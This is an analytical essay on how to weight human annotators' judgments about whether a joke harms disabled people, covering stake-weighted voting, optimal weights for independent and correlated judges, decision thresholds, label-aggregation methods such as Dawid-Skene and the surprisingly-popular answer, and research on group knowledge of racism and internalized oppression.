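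Flanigan's most serious objection is that the norm puts people in a double bind. Survivors of sexual violence may have to describe what happened to them, and trans people may have to come out, or else lose credibility on the subject. Flanigan would rather give people ways to take part anonymously.

A confidential form would spare annotators most of the publicity, but a judge with a hidden disability would still have to disclose it or have one vote instead of four. Standpoint theorists could fairly reply that Flanigan criticizes a social practice and not their theory, as she says herself, and that most of them also deny that identity alone makes someone an expert. Complete anonymity has a drawback too, because if the developer knew nothing about the 100 judges, it would never learn that all ten disabled people among them had called the joke harmful.

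### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", where a person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. They reject knowledge as a reason for extra votes, and they think stakes in a national election are similar enough for equal votes to be right. But when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule those whose lives depend on the outcome.

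Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different one of them, who votes for it, and very little to the other two, who vote against it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail. If votes are proportional to stakes, and each person's stake in her own proposal is greater than the other two people's combined, all three pass and each person has more control over her own life.

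Brighouse and Fleurbaey also offer a theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that rises more slowly as I increases, so that a gain counts for more if the person is badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person gets |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))| votes. If f is the square root, someone whose interests would rise from 16 to 25 gets one vote, and so does someone whose interests would rise from 64 to 81, though the second person gains nearly twice as much.

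If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, x wins when its supporters would gain more, measured by f, than its opponents would lose. The total of f(I) is then higher under x, so the option with the higher total always wins. The organizers need to know only the size of each person's stake, because people show which side they are on by voting.

One worry about weighting votes by stake is that slaveholders had a great deal at stake in abolition. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice, which could answer this worry because the theory could exclude the loss of an unjust privilege. But then people have to agree on a theory of justice before they vote. Angell and Huseby object that this takes one of the most important decisions away from the voters.

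Angell and Huseby also say that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, two equally well-off people would have equal stakes even if the decision hardly affected one of them. This seems to be a misreading, because the formula gives more votes to the person whose position would change more. Angell and Huseby propose weighting votes only by how much a decision affects each person, but they too assume a "moral filter" that excludes offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Someone would have to decide whether the pleasure of laughing at a disabled colleague passes the filter, so weighting by stake has its own circularity problem.

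Weighting votes by stake at least gives some weight to people who can't judge for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people with the most serious cognitive disabilities to trustees who are likely to look after their interests. Weighting votes by knowledge might give these people no weight, even though jokes about them could affect how others treat them.

### Counting the same thing twice

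Stake and knowledge can call for very different weights. Suppose a developer has to decide whether the joke hurts disabled people and whether its system should tell it. For the first decision it weights judges by what they know, and for the second by what they stand to gain or lose:

| Judge | Votes on whether the joke hurts | Votes on whether to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled for many years | 3 | 6 |
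| Disabled since last month | 1 | 6 |
| Not disabled, handled complaints about such jokes for 30 years | 3 | 0 |
| Not disabled, enjoys the joke | 1 | 1 |

No single multiplier for disabled people's votes would be right for both decisions. Any such multiplier would also leave out the complaints officer, who knows a lot but has nothing at stake.

Using a single multiplier can also count the same reason twice. Suppose all ten disabled judges have been disabled for years, and nobody else has special knowledge. The developer asks all 100 judges how much the joke would hurt a typical disabled person, on a scale where 1 is the pleasure it gives someone who enjoys it. The disabled judges say 12 on average and the other 90 say 4. The overall average is 4.8 with equal weights and 6 if each disabled judge counts three times.

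The developer then holds a vote on whether to tell the joke. The 62 judges who called it harmless all enjoy it, so they get one vote each. The ten disabled judges get six each. The other 28 neither enjoy the joke nor suffer from it, so they get none. The vote passes 62 to 60, so the system may tell the joke.

Suppose the developer triples the disabled judges' votes because they know more. They then win by 180 votes to 62. But tripling their votes counts their knowledge twice, because that knowledge has already raised the estimate of the harm from 4.8 to 6, which gave them more votes.

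The opposite mistake is also possible. If each disabled judge's stake earns them six votes on whether the joke is harmful, "harmful" wins 88 to 62. Anyone who reads the label as a finding of fact will be misled. If the developer later uses the label in a decision weighted by stake, the developer will count the disabled judges' stake twice.

Separate questions prevent this, but people could still answer dishonestly. The disabled judges' estimate of the harm determines how many votes they get. If they said 13 instead of 12, the average would rise to 6.25, and they would win by 62.5 votes to 62. People who enjoy the joke could likewise exaggerate their pleasure to gain votes. The developer could reduce the temptation by getting the estimates from one set of people and giving the votes to another.

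## How many votes an advantage in knowledge is worth

A developer that asks only whether the joke is harmful, and leaves stakes for a later decision, may accept that disabled people judge such jokes better than others do. To use that advantage when counting votes, the developer has to express it as a number. It can calculate that number if it knows how accurate the judges are and how far their mistakes overlap.

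In 1785, the French philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. It applies when either answer is equally likely beforehand to be correct, people make their mistakes independently, and everyone has the same competence, which is the probability of judging that kind of question correctly. If competence is above 50%, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. At a competence of 60%, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 71% in a group of seven and 98% in a group of 101. If competence is below 50%, adding people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

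### Weights for independent judges

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) show how to combine votes when some voters are more often right than others. Suppose a judge who is right with probability p says that the joke is harmful. She is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say this if the joke is harmful as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the developer should multiply its odds that the joke is harmful by that ratio, or divide by it if she says "harmless". For a judge who is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the developer can do this for each judge in turn.

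Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each judge then has, in effect, ln(p/(1 − p)) votes, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the side with more of these votes is more likely to be right. No other way of counting does better on average. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is less often than either of the best two alone. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the best two decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

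Halpern and colleagues point out that standard training methods treat annotators as interchangeable, which here means giving everyone the same p. Suppose instead that each of the ten disabled judges is right about such jokes 80% of the time, and each of the other 90 is right 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but Horn mentions that people are likely to learn more about a decision that will affect them, which is one reason to expect such a gap.

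The weights are then ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, for a disabled judge and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, for anyone else, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. The ten disabled judges add 13.86 for "harmful". The other 90 split 62 to 28, and their lead of 34 votes adds 13.79 for "harmless". So "harmful" wins very narrowly despite having only 38 of the 100 votes, and the probability that the joke is harmful is about 52%. If the 90 had split 63 to 27, that probability would be 32%, and "harmless" would win.

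Small errors in the accuracy figures matter just as much. If the ten are right 79% of the time instead of 80%, the probability of harm falls from 52% to 37%. If the other 90 are right 65% of the time instead of 60%, it falls below one in a thousand.

The formula also implies that a large enough group of 60% judges outweighs any expert who sometimes errs, provided the judges' mistakes are independent. A judge who is right 999 times in 1,000 gets a weight of 6.9, which is worth only 17 of the 60% judges. Weight rises from zero for a judge who is right half the time to infinity for one who is never wrong, so only a judge who is never wrong should have the final say however many others disagree.

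A judge's weight depends only on her own competence, but her influence also depends on the other voters' weights. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The third has more weight than the other two together, so she decides every question. If the first improves to 65%, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

A developer benefits from knowing which members of a group are the good judges. Suppose five of the ten disabled judges have long experience of such jokes and are right 95% of the time, while the other five are right 65% of the time. The vote of each experienced judge should count about 7.3 times as much as a non-disabled judge's, and the vote of each of the others about 1.5 times as much. A developer that knows only the group's average would give all ten the same weight, and would see a tie if the five experienced judges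 called a joke harmful and the other five called it harmless.

These weights are correct only under assumptions listed in a later article, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. The judges must share the same goal, their abilities must be known, they must vote independently, and the two options must be symmetric. Shapley and Grofman say their models do not apply when people's preferences differ so much that they could not agree even on the criteria for a good choice, but they think many apparent disagreements about ends are really disagreements about what will happen. In the joke example, the judges would at least have to mean the same thing by "harmful".

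The votes on the joke fit the assumption of independence very badly. If the joke is harmless, each disabled judge had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the probability that all ten were wrong is about one in ten million. If the joke is harmful, each of the other 90 judges had a 40% chance of being wrong, and the probability that at least 62 of them were wrong is about three in 100 million. Either the accuracy figures are mistaken or many of the judges' errors were not independent.

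### When people make the same mistakes

Judges with similar lives tend to make similar mistakes. Many non-disabled people may assume that nobody minds the joke because they have never heard anyone complain. The ten disabled judges may all have read the same article about such jokes. When errors are correlated in this way, the votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would.

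*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the number of independent experts who would be as informative as a correlated group. If n experts' errors have correlation r, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the group is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. The formula assumes that errors vary in size, so it is only a rough approximation for yes-or-no votes. At r = 0.1, ten experts are worth about 5.3 independent ones, 90 are worth about 9.1, and a million are worth no more than ten.

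The table shows the total weight on each side when the disabled judges are right 80% of the time and the others 60% of the time:

| Correlation of errors | Ten disabled judges, all saying "harmful" | Ninety others, if all say "harmless" | Lead for "harmless" if the ninety split 62–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 in both groups | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 among the ten, 0.1 among the ninety | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

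With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, ten unanimous disabled judges outweigh 90 unanimous opponents, and would outweigh even a million. This is a reason to let a small group decide even though everyone else's answers are still some evidence. But if the correlation among the ten is 0.5, they no longer outweigh 90 unanimous opponents, though they still outweigh 90 people who split 62 to 28 against them.

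The correlations also change how much each vote should count. With no correlation, a disabled judge should have 3.4 votes to each non-disabled judge's one. With a correlation of 0.1 in both groups, the ratio is about 18 to 1, because there are more non-disabled judges and each adds less new information. If the correlation among the ten disabled judges is 0.5 and the other stays at 0.1, the ratio is about 6 to 1. The right ratio would also change if the developer recruited another 90 non-disabled judges, even if everyone's accuracy stayed the same, so it isn't a fixed measure of what disabled people know.

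Shapley and Grofman also suggest treating each correlated group as a single voter. The developer would find the best way to combine the answers within each group, estimate how often the combined answer is right, and weight it by the usual formula. This can put a small group at a disadvantage. If the ten disabled judges formed one such voter and the other 90 were fully independent, the ten's combined answer could be wrong only about once in a million times if it were to outweigh the others' lead of 34 votes.

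Unanimity isn't always reassuring, either. Shapley and Grofman describe an extreme case in which someone has deceived or bribed exactly one of three advisers into giving the wrong answer, and nobody knows which one. If all three agree, they must all be wrong.

Majority votes can also enlarge a bias that most people share. Suppose each judge generally calls 55% of rude comments harmful, but only 45% of equally rude comments about disabled people. If 15 such judges vote independently on each comment, the majority will call about 65% of the general comments harmful but only 35% of those about disabled people, so the gap grows from ten points to about 30. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that shared biases can grow this way in small crowds.

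Consciousness-raising makes the problem harder because the meetings may make each participant a better judge but also lead them all to share the same mistakes. Suppose ten people start at 70% accuracy with a correlation of 0.1. Their unanimous verdict has a weight of about 4.5. If the meetings raise their accuracy to 80% but the correlation to 0.5, the weight falls to 2.5, so the group provides less evidence even though each member has improved. If accuracy instead rises to 90% and the correlation only to 0.3, the weight rises to 5.9.

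Ten people who always agree may be copying one another, or they may be good judges. Agreement alone doesn't show which, because accurate judges also tend to agree. Two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of questions, while two who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%.

### False alarms and missed harms

So far, each judge has had a single accuracy figure. But a judge can make two kinds of error about a joke, missing a real harm or reporting one that isn't there. Someone who reports harm in every joke never misses a real one, but the developer learns nothing from her reports.

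Suppose affected people report harm in 80% of harmful cases (their hit rate) and in 30% of harmless ones (their false-alarm rate). Outsiders notice less and report harm in 30% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. The weight of an answer is now the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability when there is harm and its probability when there isn't. An affected person's report of harm has a weight of ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. An outsider's report of no harm has a weight of ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, which is negative because it counts against harm.

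| Answer | Affected person | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| "Harm" | +0.98 | +1.10 |
| "No harm" | −1.25 | −0.25 |

One affected person's report of harm therefore offsets about 3.9 outsiders' reports of no harm. But no single multiplier fits the whole table. An affected person's report of no harm should count about five times as much as an outsider's, because affected people would probably have noticed a harm and outsiders probably wouldn't. An affected person's report of harm should count slightly less than an outsider's, because outsiders rarely report harm without good reason.

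This can make a majority vote for one answer evidence for the other. If the joke were harmless, about nine of the 90 non-disabled judges would call it harmful, and if it were harmful, about 27 would. Twenty-eight did, so their 62 to 28 vote for "harmless" is strong evidence that the joke is harmful, even before the developer looks at the ten disabled judges' answers. These rates also fit the votes much better than accuracies of 80% and 60% did, though many other rates would fit them too.

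The weight of affected people's reports depends heavily on their false-alarm rate. If they report harm in 60% of harmless cases instead of 30%, their reports of harm have a weight of only 0.29, and each offsets about 1.1 outsiders' reports of no harm. They still notice as many real harms, but their reports are less able to distinguish those from harmless cases. A developer that knows only that a group is sensitive to harm therefore can't tell whether to give each member's report of harm nearly four votes or hardly more than one. The ratings in the Cornell study suggest, though, that greater sensitivity doesn't have to bring more false alarms.

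A computer simulation gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by giving each person a single weight. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared two ways of combining labels from 12 simulated annotators. One gave each annotator a single weight for reliability, and the other estimated separate error rates for each true answer. The second method was about 4 to 7 percentage points more accurate when the annotators' errors didn't depend on the true answer, and 8.7 to 10.6 points more accurate when they did. The simulated annotators were sorting products, so the exact figures would be different for jokes.

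### When to act on a doubtful answer

A developer doesn't have to be sure the joke is harmful to stop its system from telling it. Let m be how bad it is to tell a harmful joke, c how bad it is to refuse to tell a harmless one, and P the probability that the joke is harmful. Refusing is better when P × m > (1 − P) × c, or equivalently when P > c/(c + m). If telling a harmful joke is four times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold is 20%. The system should then refuse even if the 90 split 63 to 27, which leaves a 32% probability of harm. If refusing a harmless joke is four times as bad as telling a harmful one, the threshold is 80%, and a 52% probability of harm is too low to justify refusing.

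The harm from each kind of error should change the threshold without changing the judges' weights. In the simplest version of the joke example, making one error four times as harmful shifts the threshold by ln 4, or 1.386, which is exactly the weight of one disabled judge's vote. A developer that instead multiplied all ten disabled judges' votes by four would add the weight of 30 more disabled judges.

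The same applies to what the developer knew before it asked anyone. If only one in five jokes of this kind is harmful, the starting odds of harm are 1 to 4, which again cancel one disabled judge's vote and lower the probability of harm from 52% to 21%. When one option is preferred, or believed more likely to be right, Shapley and Grofman would require more than half of the weighted vote to overturn it. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* also derives the conditions under which the best rule is a biased or qualified majority.

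Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, recommend choosing a rule for combining annotators' labels to suit the task. A live video channel that tolerates no sexism would want to catch every subtle case, whereas a large social network might remove a post only if most users would find it sexist. They compared the majority label with the label that the fewest annotators chose, whoever those annotators were. In one set of posts, using the least popular label raised the share marked sexist by about three percentage points. When they trained two language models on the labels, the difference grew to roughly 10 to 20 points. A developer that lowers its threshold for labelling posts sexist may therefore end up with a much stricter system than it intended.

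A developer can set different thresholds for different products only if it stores more than a yes-or-no answer. It could store the estimated probability of harm or the split of the votes, which can differ. In the example, 38% of the judges called the joke harmful, while the probability that it was harmful was 52%.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives another reason to keep the split. Kohli trained language models on sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Models trained on the full split of labels were better at predicting which pairs people would disagree about than models trained on only the majority label (a correlation of 0.64 with actual disagreement, against 0.49). Getting most of this benefit took about 20 to 50 annotators per pair, and many projects use only three to five.

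### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All these calculations require an estimate of each judge's accuracy. If the developer knew the correct answers to some questions, it could ask each judge those questions and count the mistakes. But people disagree about which answers to moral questions are correct, and even about whether any are. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that researchers who test AI systems on moral dilemmas tacitly assume that there are moral facts and that people can know them.

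The statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate accuracy without an answer key. They designed it for medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows who is right. For a set of jokes, it works like this:

1. Make a first guess at which jokes are harmful, for example by majority vote.
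2. Estimate each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate by comparing her answers with the guesses.
3. Use these rates to work out a new probability that each joke is harmful, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Weighting a person's vote by how often she agrees with the majority often works well when most people are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Shapley and Grofman cite a result that, under reasonable assumptions, weights estimated this way are close to ideal. They also mention a researcher who combined students' exam answers by choosing the most popular answer to each question. The combined answers scored well above the students' average.

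But when most judges share a blind spot, the method gives too little weight to the judges who don't. Suppose the judges rate 100 jokes, and the 90 non-disabled judges all call the same 20 harmful and the other 80 harmless. The ten disabled judges agree about the 20 but also call 30 of the 80 harmful. If the first guess about each joke is the majority's answer, the disabled judges seem to have a false-alarm rate of 30/80, or 37.5%, and the others seem to make no mistakes. The second round therefore gives the disabled judges' reports of harm less weight, and the guesses about the jokes stay the same. If the ten were right about all 30 jokes, they raised no false alarms, and the other 90 missed 30 of the 50 harmful jokes.

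The method goes wrong here because it assumes that people's responses are independent given the right answer, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption. If that were true, 90 people would be far less likely to make the same 30 mistakes than ten people would, so the method treats the ten as mistaken.

The same votes would also fit equally well if every harmful joke were harmless and every harmless one harmful, with everyone's error rates adjusted to match. The researcher has to rule out one of the two possibilities beforehand, usually by assuming that most people do better than chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore specifies which way round the answers go.

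Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found the same weakness in an experiment with 13 AI systems, several of which were versions of the same model. On one set of exam questions, the largest group of related systems was also the least accurate. Dawid and Skene's method and similar methods still ranked this group as the most reliable, because its members agreed with one another. These methods did worse than a simple majority vote.

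Berti-Equille then counted each group of related systems as about one vote, which raised accuracy on 160 questions from 62% under majority vote to 72%. Across 2,852 combinations of systems, however, discounting the largest group improved the results if that group was weaker than the rest and made them worse if it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell these cases apart from the answers alone. A developer has the same difficulty with a group of disabled judges who agree with one another, since they may share an insight or a mistake.

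Twenty questions with known answers were enough to solve the problem for the AI systems. On three of the four question sets, using those twenty to pick the single best system gave better results than any method of combining answers. A developer could do something similar for the factual part of its question, for example by asking judges to predict how disabled people reacted to certain jokes and checking the predictions. That would show who understands the effects of such jokes, but not who is best at deciding whether the effects make a joke wrong.

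Singer and colleagues tried Dawid and Skene's method on morally loaded labels, using 5,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. A simple majority vote did better than the method, and also better than the theoretically best weights, estimated from the reference answers. They suggest this was because the annotators were already very reliable and many had rated too few comments to give a good estimate of their accuracy. The reference answers in such data are themselves people's judgments, so this doesn't really test whether Dawid and Skene's method finds the right moral answers.

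### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Another method is for questions that most people get wrong and a better-informed minority gets right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. A minority said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who said no also expected most people to say yes. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. The method picks the answer that is more popular than predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

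To see why this works, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know these figures but don't know which case is true, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60% say yes, which is lower than the average prediction. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, which makes it "surprisingly popular". Prelec and colleagues prove that the correct answer always does better than predicted if people reason perfectly from shared background knowledge and some of them vote for the wrong answer. They also prove that no method can reliably identify the correct answer from votes and confidence alone, because two questions with different correct answers can produce exactly the same votes and levels of confidence.

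In the joke example, suppose the 62 who say "harmless" predict on average that 15% of people will say "harmful", and the 38 who say "harmful" predict 45%. The average prediction is about 26%, below the actual 38%, so the method's answer is "harmful". But if the first group predicts 40% and the second 50%, the average is about 44%, above the actual 38%, so the answer is "harmless".

The developer doesn't need to know which judges are disabled, so no one has to disclose a disability. Sebastian Seung, one of the inventors, told PsyPost that the method makes no assumption about who has the special information. Judges could still try to manipulate the result by understating how many others will choose the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

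Across 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art prices show how a majority vote can override expert knowledge. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, while a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. Most of the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for each person.

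None of these items was a moral question, and there seems to be no published test of the method on moral ones. The inventors say it can handle questions whose answers nobody can check, including legal and historical disputes. But a moral opinion can be surprisingly popular because people are ashamed to admit to it. Suppose 35% of people privately think a slur against disabled people is harmless but rarely say so, and everyone predicts that only 15% think it. The method would then select "harmless" as the correct answer.

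## Evidence on accuracy and on disagreement within groups

The weight a disabled judge's answer deserves depends on how often she misses real harms and how often she reports harms that aren't there. Opinion polls usually measure neither rate. A poll can show that Black Americans are much more likely than white Americans to say that the police treat Black people less fairly, but not which group is closer to the truth. Researchers need questions with known answers to find that out.

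### Knowledge of past racism

In *The Marley Hypothesis* (2013), the psychologists Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter proposed that white Americans see less racism in the present partly because they know less about racism in the past. The name comes from Bob Marley, who sang in "Buffalo Soldier" that people who know their history know where they come from.

In one study, researchers gave 199 white and 74 Black students a list of statements about past racism and asked whether each was true. Some described well-documented events, and others were plausible but made up. Hazlitt's *The Marley Hypothesis*, a magazine article about the study, quotes one of the true statements, that the FBI had used illegal techniques such as hidden microphones.

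Black students accepted more of the true statements than white students did, but not more of the false ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. This matters because someone who believes every accusation of racism would accept more of both. Suppose that both groups accept 40% of the false statements, while Black students accept 80% of the true ones and white students 60%. A Black student's judgment that a statement is true then doubles the odds that it is, while a white student's multiplies them by 1.5.

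The Black students also saw more racism in present-day society. In both groups, students who knew more history tended to see more racism, and the difference in knowledge statistically accounted for part of the gap between the groups. Lynch (2013) quotes Adams, who found it remarkable that people in mainstream society "manage to remain ignorant of this history".

However, the Black students came from two historically Black universities and the white students from one university in the Midwest. The Black students may have known more because of what their universities taught, which a white student there might also have learned. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by testing 111 white and 43 Black students at a single, racially diverse university. The white students again knew less, and this again helped explain why they saw less systemic racism.

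In *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018) report two replications in another region, with a total of 228 white and 192 Black students. Neither found a significant difference in knowledge between the groups, and the gap was much smaller than in the earlier work. The effect of race on how much racism students saw was also only about a quarter to a half as large. With 420 students, the replications could have missed a small difference in knowledge, but probably not a large one. The researchers suggest that the result may depend on the region and the university.

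Politics may be part of the reason. Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick gave a similar quiz to 463 white adults for *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022), and the Republicans knew less than the Democrats. *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (Dolan, 2022) quotes one of the quiz's false statements, that a man named Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. If white people differ this much among themselves, whether researchers find that they know less than Black people on average will depend on which white people are tested.

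Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025), in *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, tested 205 Black and white participants on the history of voting rights. Historical knowledge explained the racial gap in perceptions of voter suppression only among participants whose racial identity was important to them.

### What the history tests leave out

Only half of each Marley study measures accuracy. The statements about the past are true or false, but the questions about the present often have no known answer. In one example from Zell and Lesick's study, several people enter a restaurant together, and the server attends to all the white customers before the only person of color. People who scored badly on the history quiz were more likely to say that this did not indicate racism. They may have been wrong, but nobody can check, because the server is fictional and the description doesn't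 give a motive.

Experiments that try to change people's perceptions of racism also don't show whether those perceptions become more accurate. In Bonam and colleagues' second study, people who learned how American housing policy had harmed Black people acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. In *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, people who saw Black History Month displays from mostly Black schools rated racism in American society at 4.13 on average, compared with 3.84 for displays from mostly white schools and 3.38 for a control group. In both studies, information affected how much racism people reported, but a moving display could also lead someone to see racism where there is none.

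The same information can also shift people's views in opposite directions. Rojas Melo Silva and colleagues gave some of 243 participants a lesson on historical racism in voting policy. The lesson increased how much racism people perceived most among those who identified only weakly with their race, but reduced it among white participants who identified strongly with theirs.

*Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) helps to explain why a single study can't settle whether marginalized people know more. Jeong restates this as a causal claim. Oppression can improve people's ability to investigate a subject, for instance by teaching them to see it from dominant people's perspective as well as their own, but it can also deprive them of schooling, money and professional contacts. The strong version of the claim is that oppression improves people's abilities across a whole subject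 if these resources are held fixed. The weak version is that it helps with some part of the subject. For example, growing up in a low caste might help a researcher understand why low-caste women struggle to get disaster relief.

Comparing students with students holds some of those resources fixed, so it is a reasonable test of the strong version. But a developer needs to know how accurate its actual annotators are, including any who had little schooling. A history quiz also tests only a small part of what someone needs to know to judge a joke.

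### When the rate of discrimination is known

Experiments with fictitious job applications provide a better check on beliefs about the present. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known American one in 2004. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one reply from an employer, while those with Black-sounding names had to send about 15.

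In *Beliefs about Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies*, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth asked a representative sample of Americans to estimate the second figure. The estimates differed widely, especially between Democrats and Republicans. When people were told the correct figure, their beliefs about discrimination moved closer together, but their support for policies to help Black people did not. Agreement on the facts may therefore not bring agreement on what to do about them. Similarly, if the 62 judges who called the joke harmless learned how much it hurt their disabled colleagues, some might still call it harmless.

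Victims can also miss discrimination against themselves. For *Relative Deprivation and Working Women* (1982), the psychologist Faye Crosby surveyed workers in Newton, Massachusetts. The women earned less than men in comparable jobs and knew that employers discriminated against women in general, but few thought they had personally been discriminated against.

A woman who learns that one male colleague earns more than she does can think of many innocent reasons, such as his longer service. A pattern appears only when she compares many cases. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Biases in the Perception of Discrimination* (1986), Crosby and colleagues gave male students information about pay at a fictional company. The students were better at noticing discrimination against women when they saw all the figures together than when they saw them a little at a time.

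This supports the standpoint theorists' view that people have to work for their understanding, because women who meet and compare their pay will notice what each would miss on her own. But it also shows that an outsider may be best placed to see a pattern. A male payroll clerk who sees everyone's salary could know more about pay discrimination than any of the women it affects, though he would be a poor guide to how their managers talk to them.

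### Accepting an unfair system

The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even if they do badly in it. They called this "system justification". It is one possible cause of internalized oppression, in which people come to accept others' prejudices about their own group.

Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, cites Jost's estimate that 40% to 50% of people in disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias in favor of more advantaged groups. Poor people, for example, often associate good things more readily with rich people than with poor people. Believing the system is fair can also be comforting. The philosopher Susan Brison, who survived a rape and attempted murder, wrote that women may find it less painful to blame themselves for an assault than to believe they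 could be attacked at any time.

Engelstad uses such evidence against José Medina's claim that oppression tends to make people humble, curious and open-minded. People constantly treated as inferior may lose confidence and defer too much to those with power. They may also be too tired to question what they hear. Engelstad imagines a poor single mother who blames herself for her troubles because this is easier than asking why she gets so little support. When her child is older and she has more time, she starts to wonder why nurseries are so expensive, and eventually campaigns for single parents.

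Some people stop trying to understand their situation. Engelstad calls this epistemic hopelessness, the sense that trying is pointless because the world is confusing and nothing one does will change it. It differs from carefully concluding that a situation is hopeless, which may be correct.

Engelstad doesn't reject Medina's view entirely. Meeting others with similar experiences can give people confidence, time and a reason to get the facts right, so the virtues Medina describes may be reliable when people develop them together. A developer might therefore get better answers from people who have been active in disability groups than from disabled people it recruits one by one, but it would have to allow for mistakes that members of the same group may share.

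The evidence on bias calls for caution. A quick association between wealth and goodness is not a considered judgment, and a woman who makes similar associations about men may still recognize a sexist joke. If 40% to 50% of a disadvantaged group show bias against it, half or more don't, and the share who show that bias may be higher in the advantaged group. Some researchers have claimed that disadvantaged people are sometimes keener than others to defend the social system. Mark Brandt tested this in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), using surveys of more than 150,000 people, and found no consistent evidence for it.

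### Using internalized oppression to dismiss people

In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward criticize arguments that oppressed people in general lack good judgment because some of them have internalized their oppression. Their examples include claims that women who have cosmetic surgery are "dupes", and Jason Stanley's claim that propaganda leads oppressed groups to believe in their own inferiority.

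Dular and Ward have three objections to this reasoning. First, it needs evidence of how common internalized oppression is, and the arguments they criticize don't provide any. Second, members of dominant groups are more likely to accept oppressive ideas, because they benefit from them. Third, behavior can be misleading. A woman who gives up her job to look after her children may do so because her husband earns more, not because she believes that women belong at home.

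Dular and Ward also argue that such arguments do harm. People who are repeatedly told that their judgment is damaged can find it harder to trust their own judgment, and people in power gain an excuse not to listen to them. Dular and Ward quote a transgender person who was afraid to mention ordinary doubts to a doctor, because the doctor might see them as a reason to refuse treatment.

A claim about internalized oppression can be harmful and still be true, and Engelstad does cite evidence of the kind Dular and Ward ask for. But Dular and Ward are right that what matters is how accurate a group is compared with other groups. If 40% of disabled people wrongly believe that a cruel joke is harmless, disabled people as a group are still better judges of it than a group in which 70% believe this.

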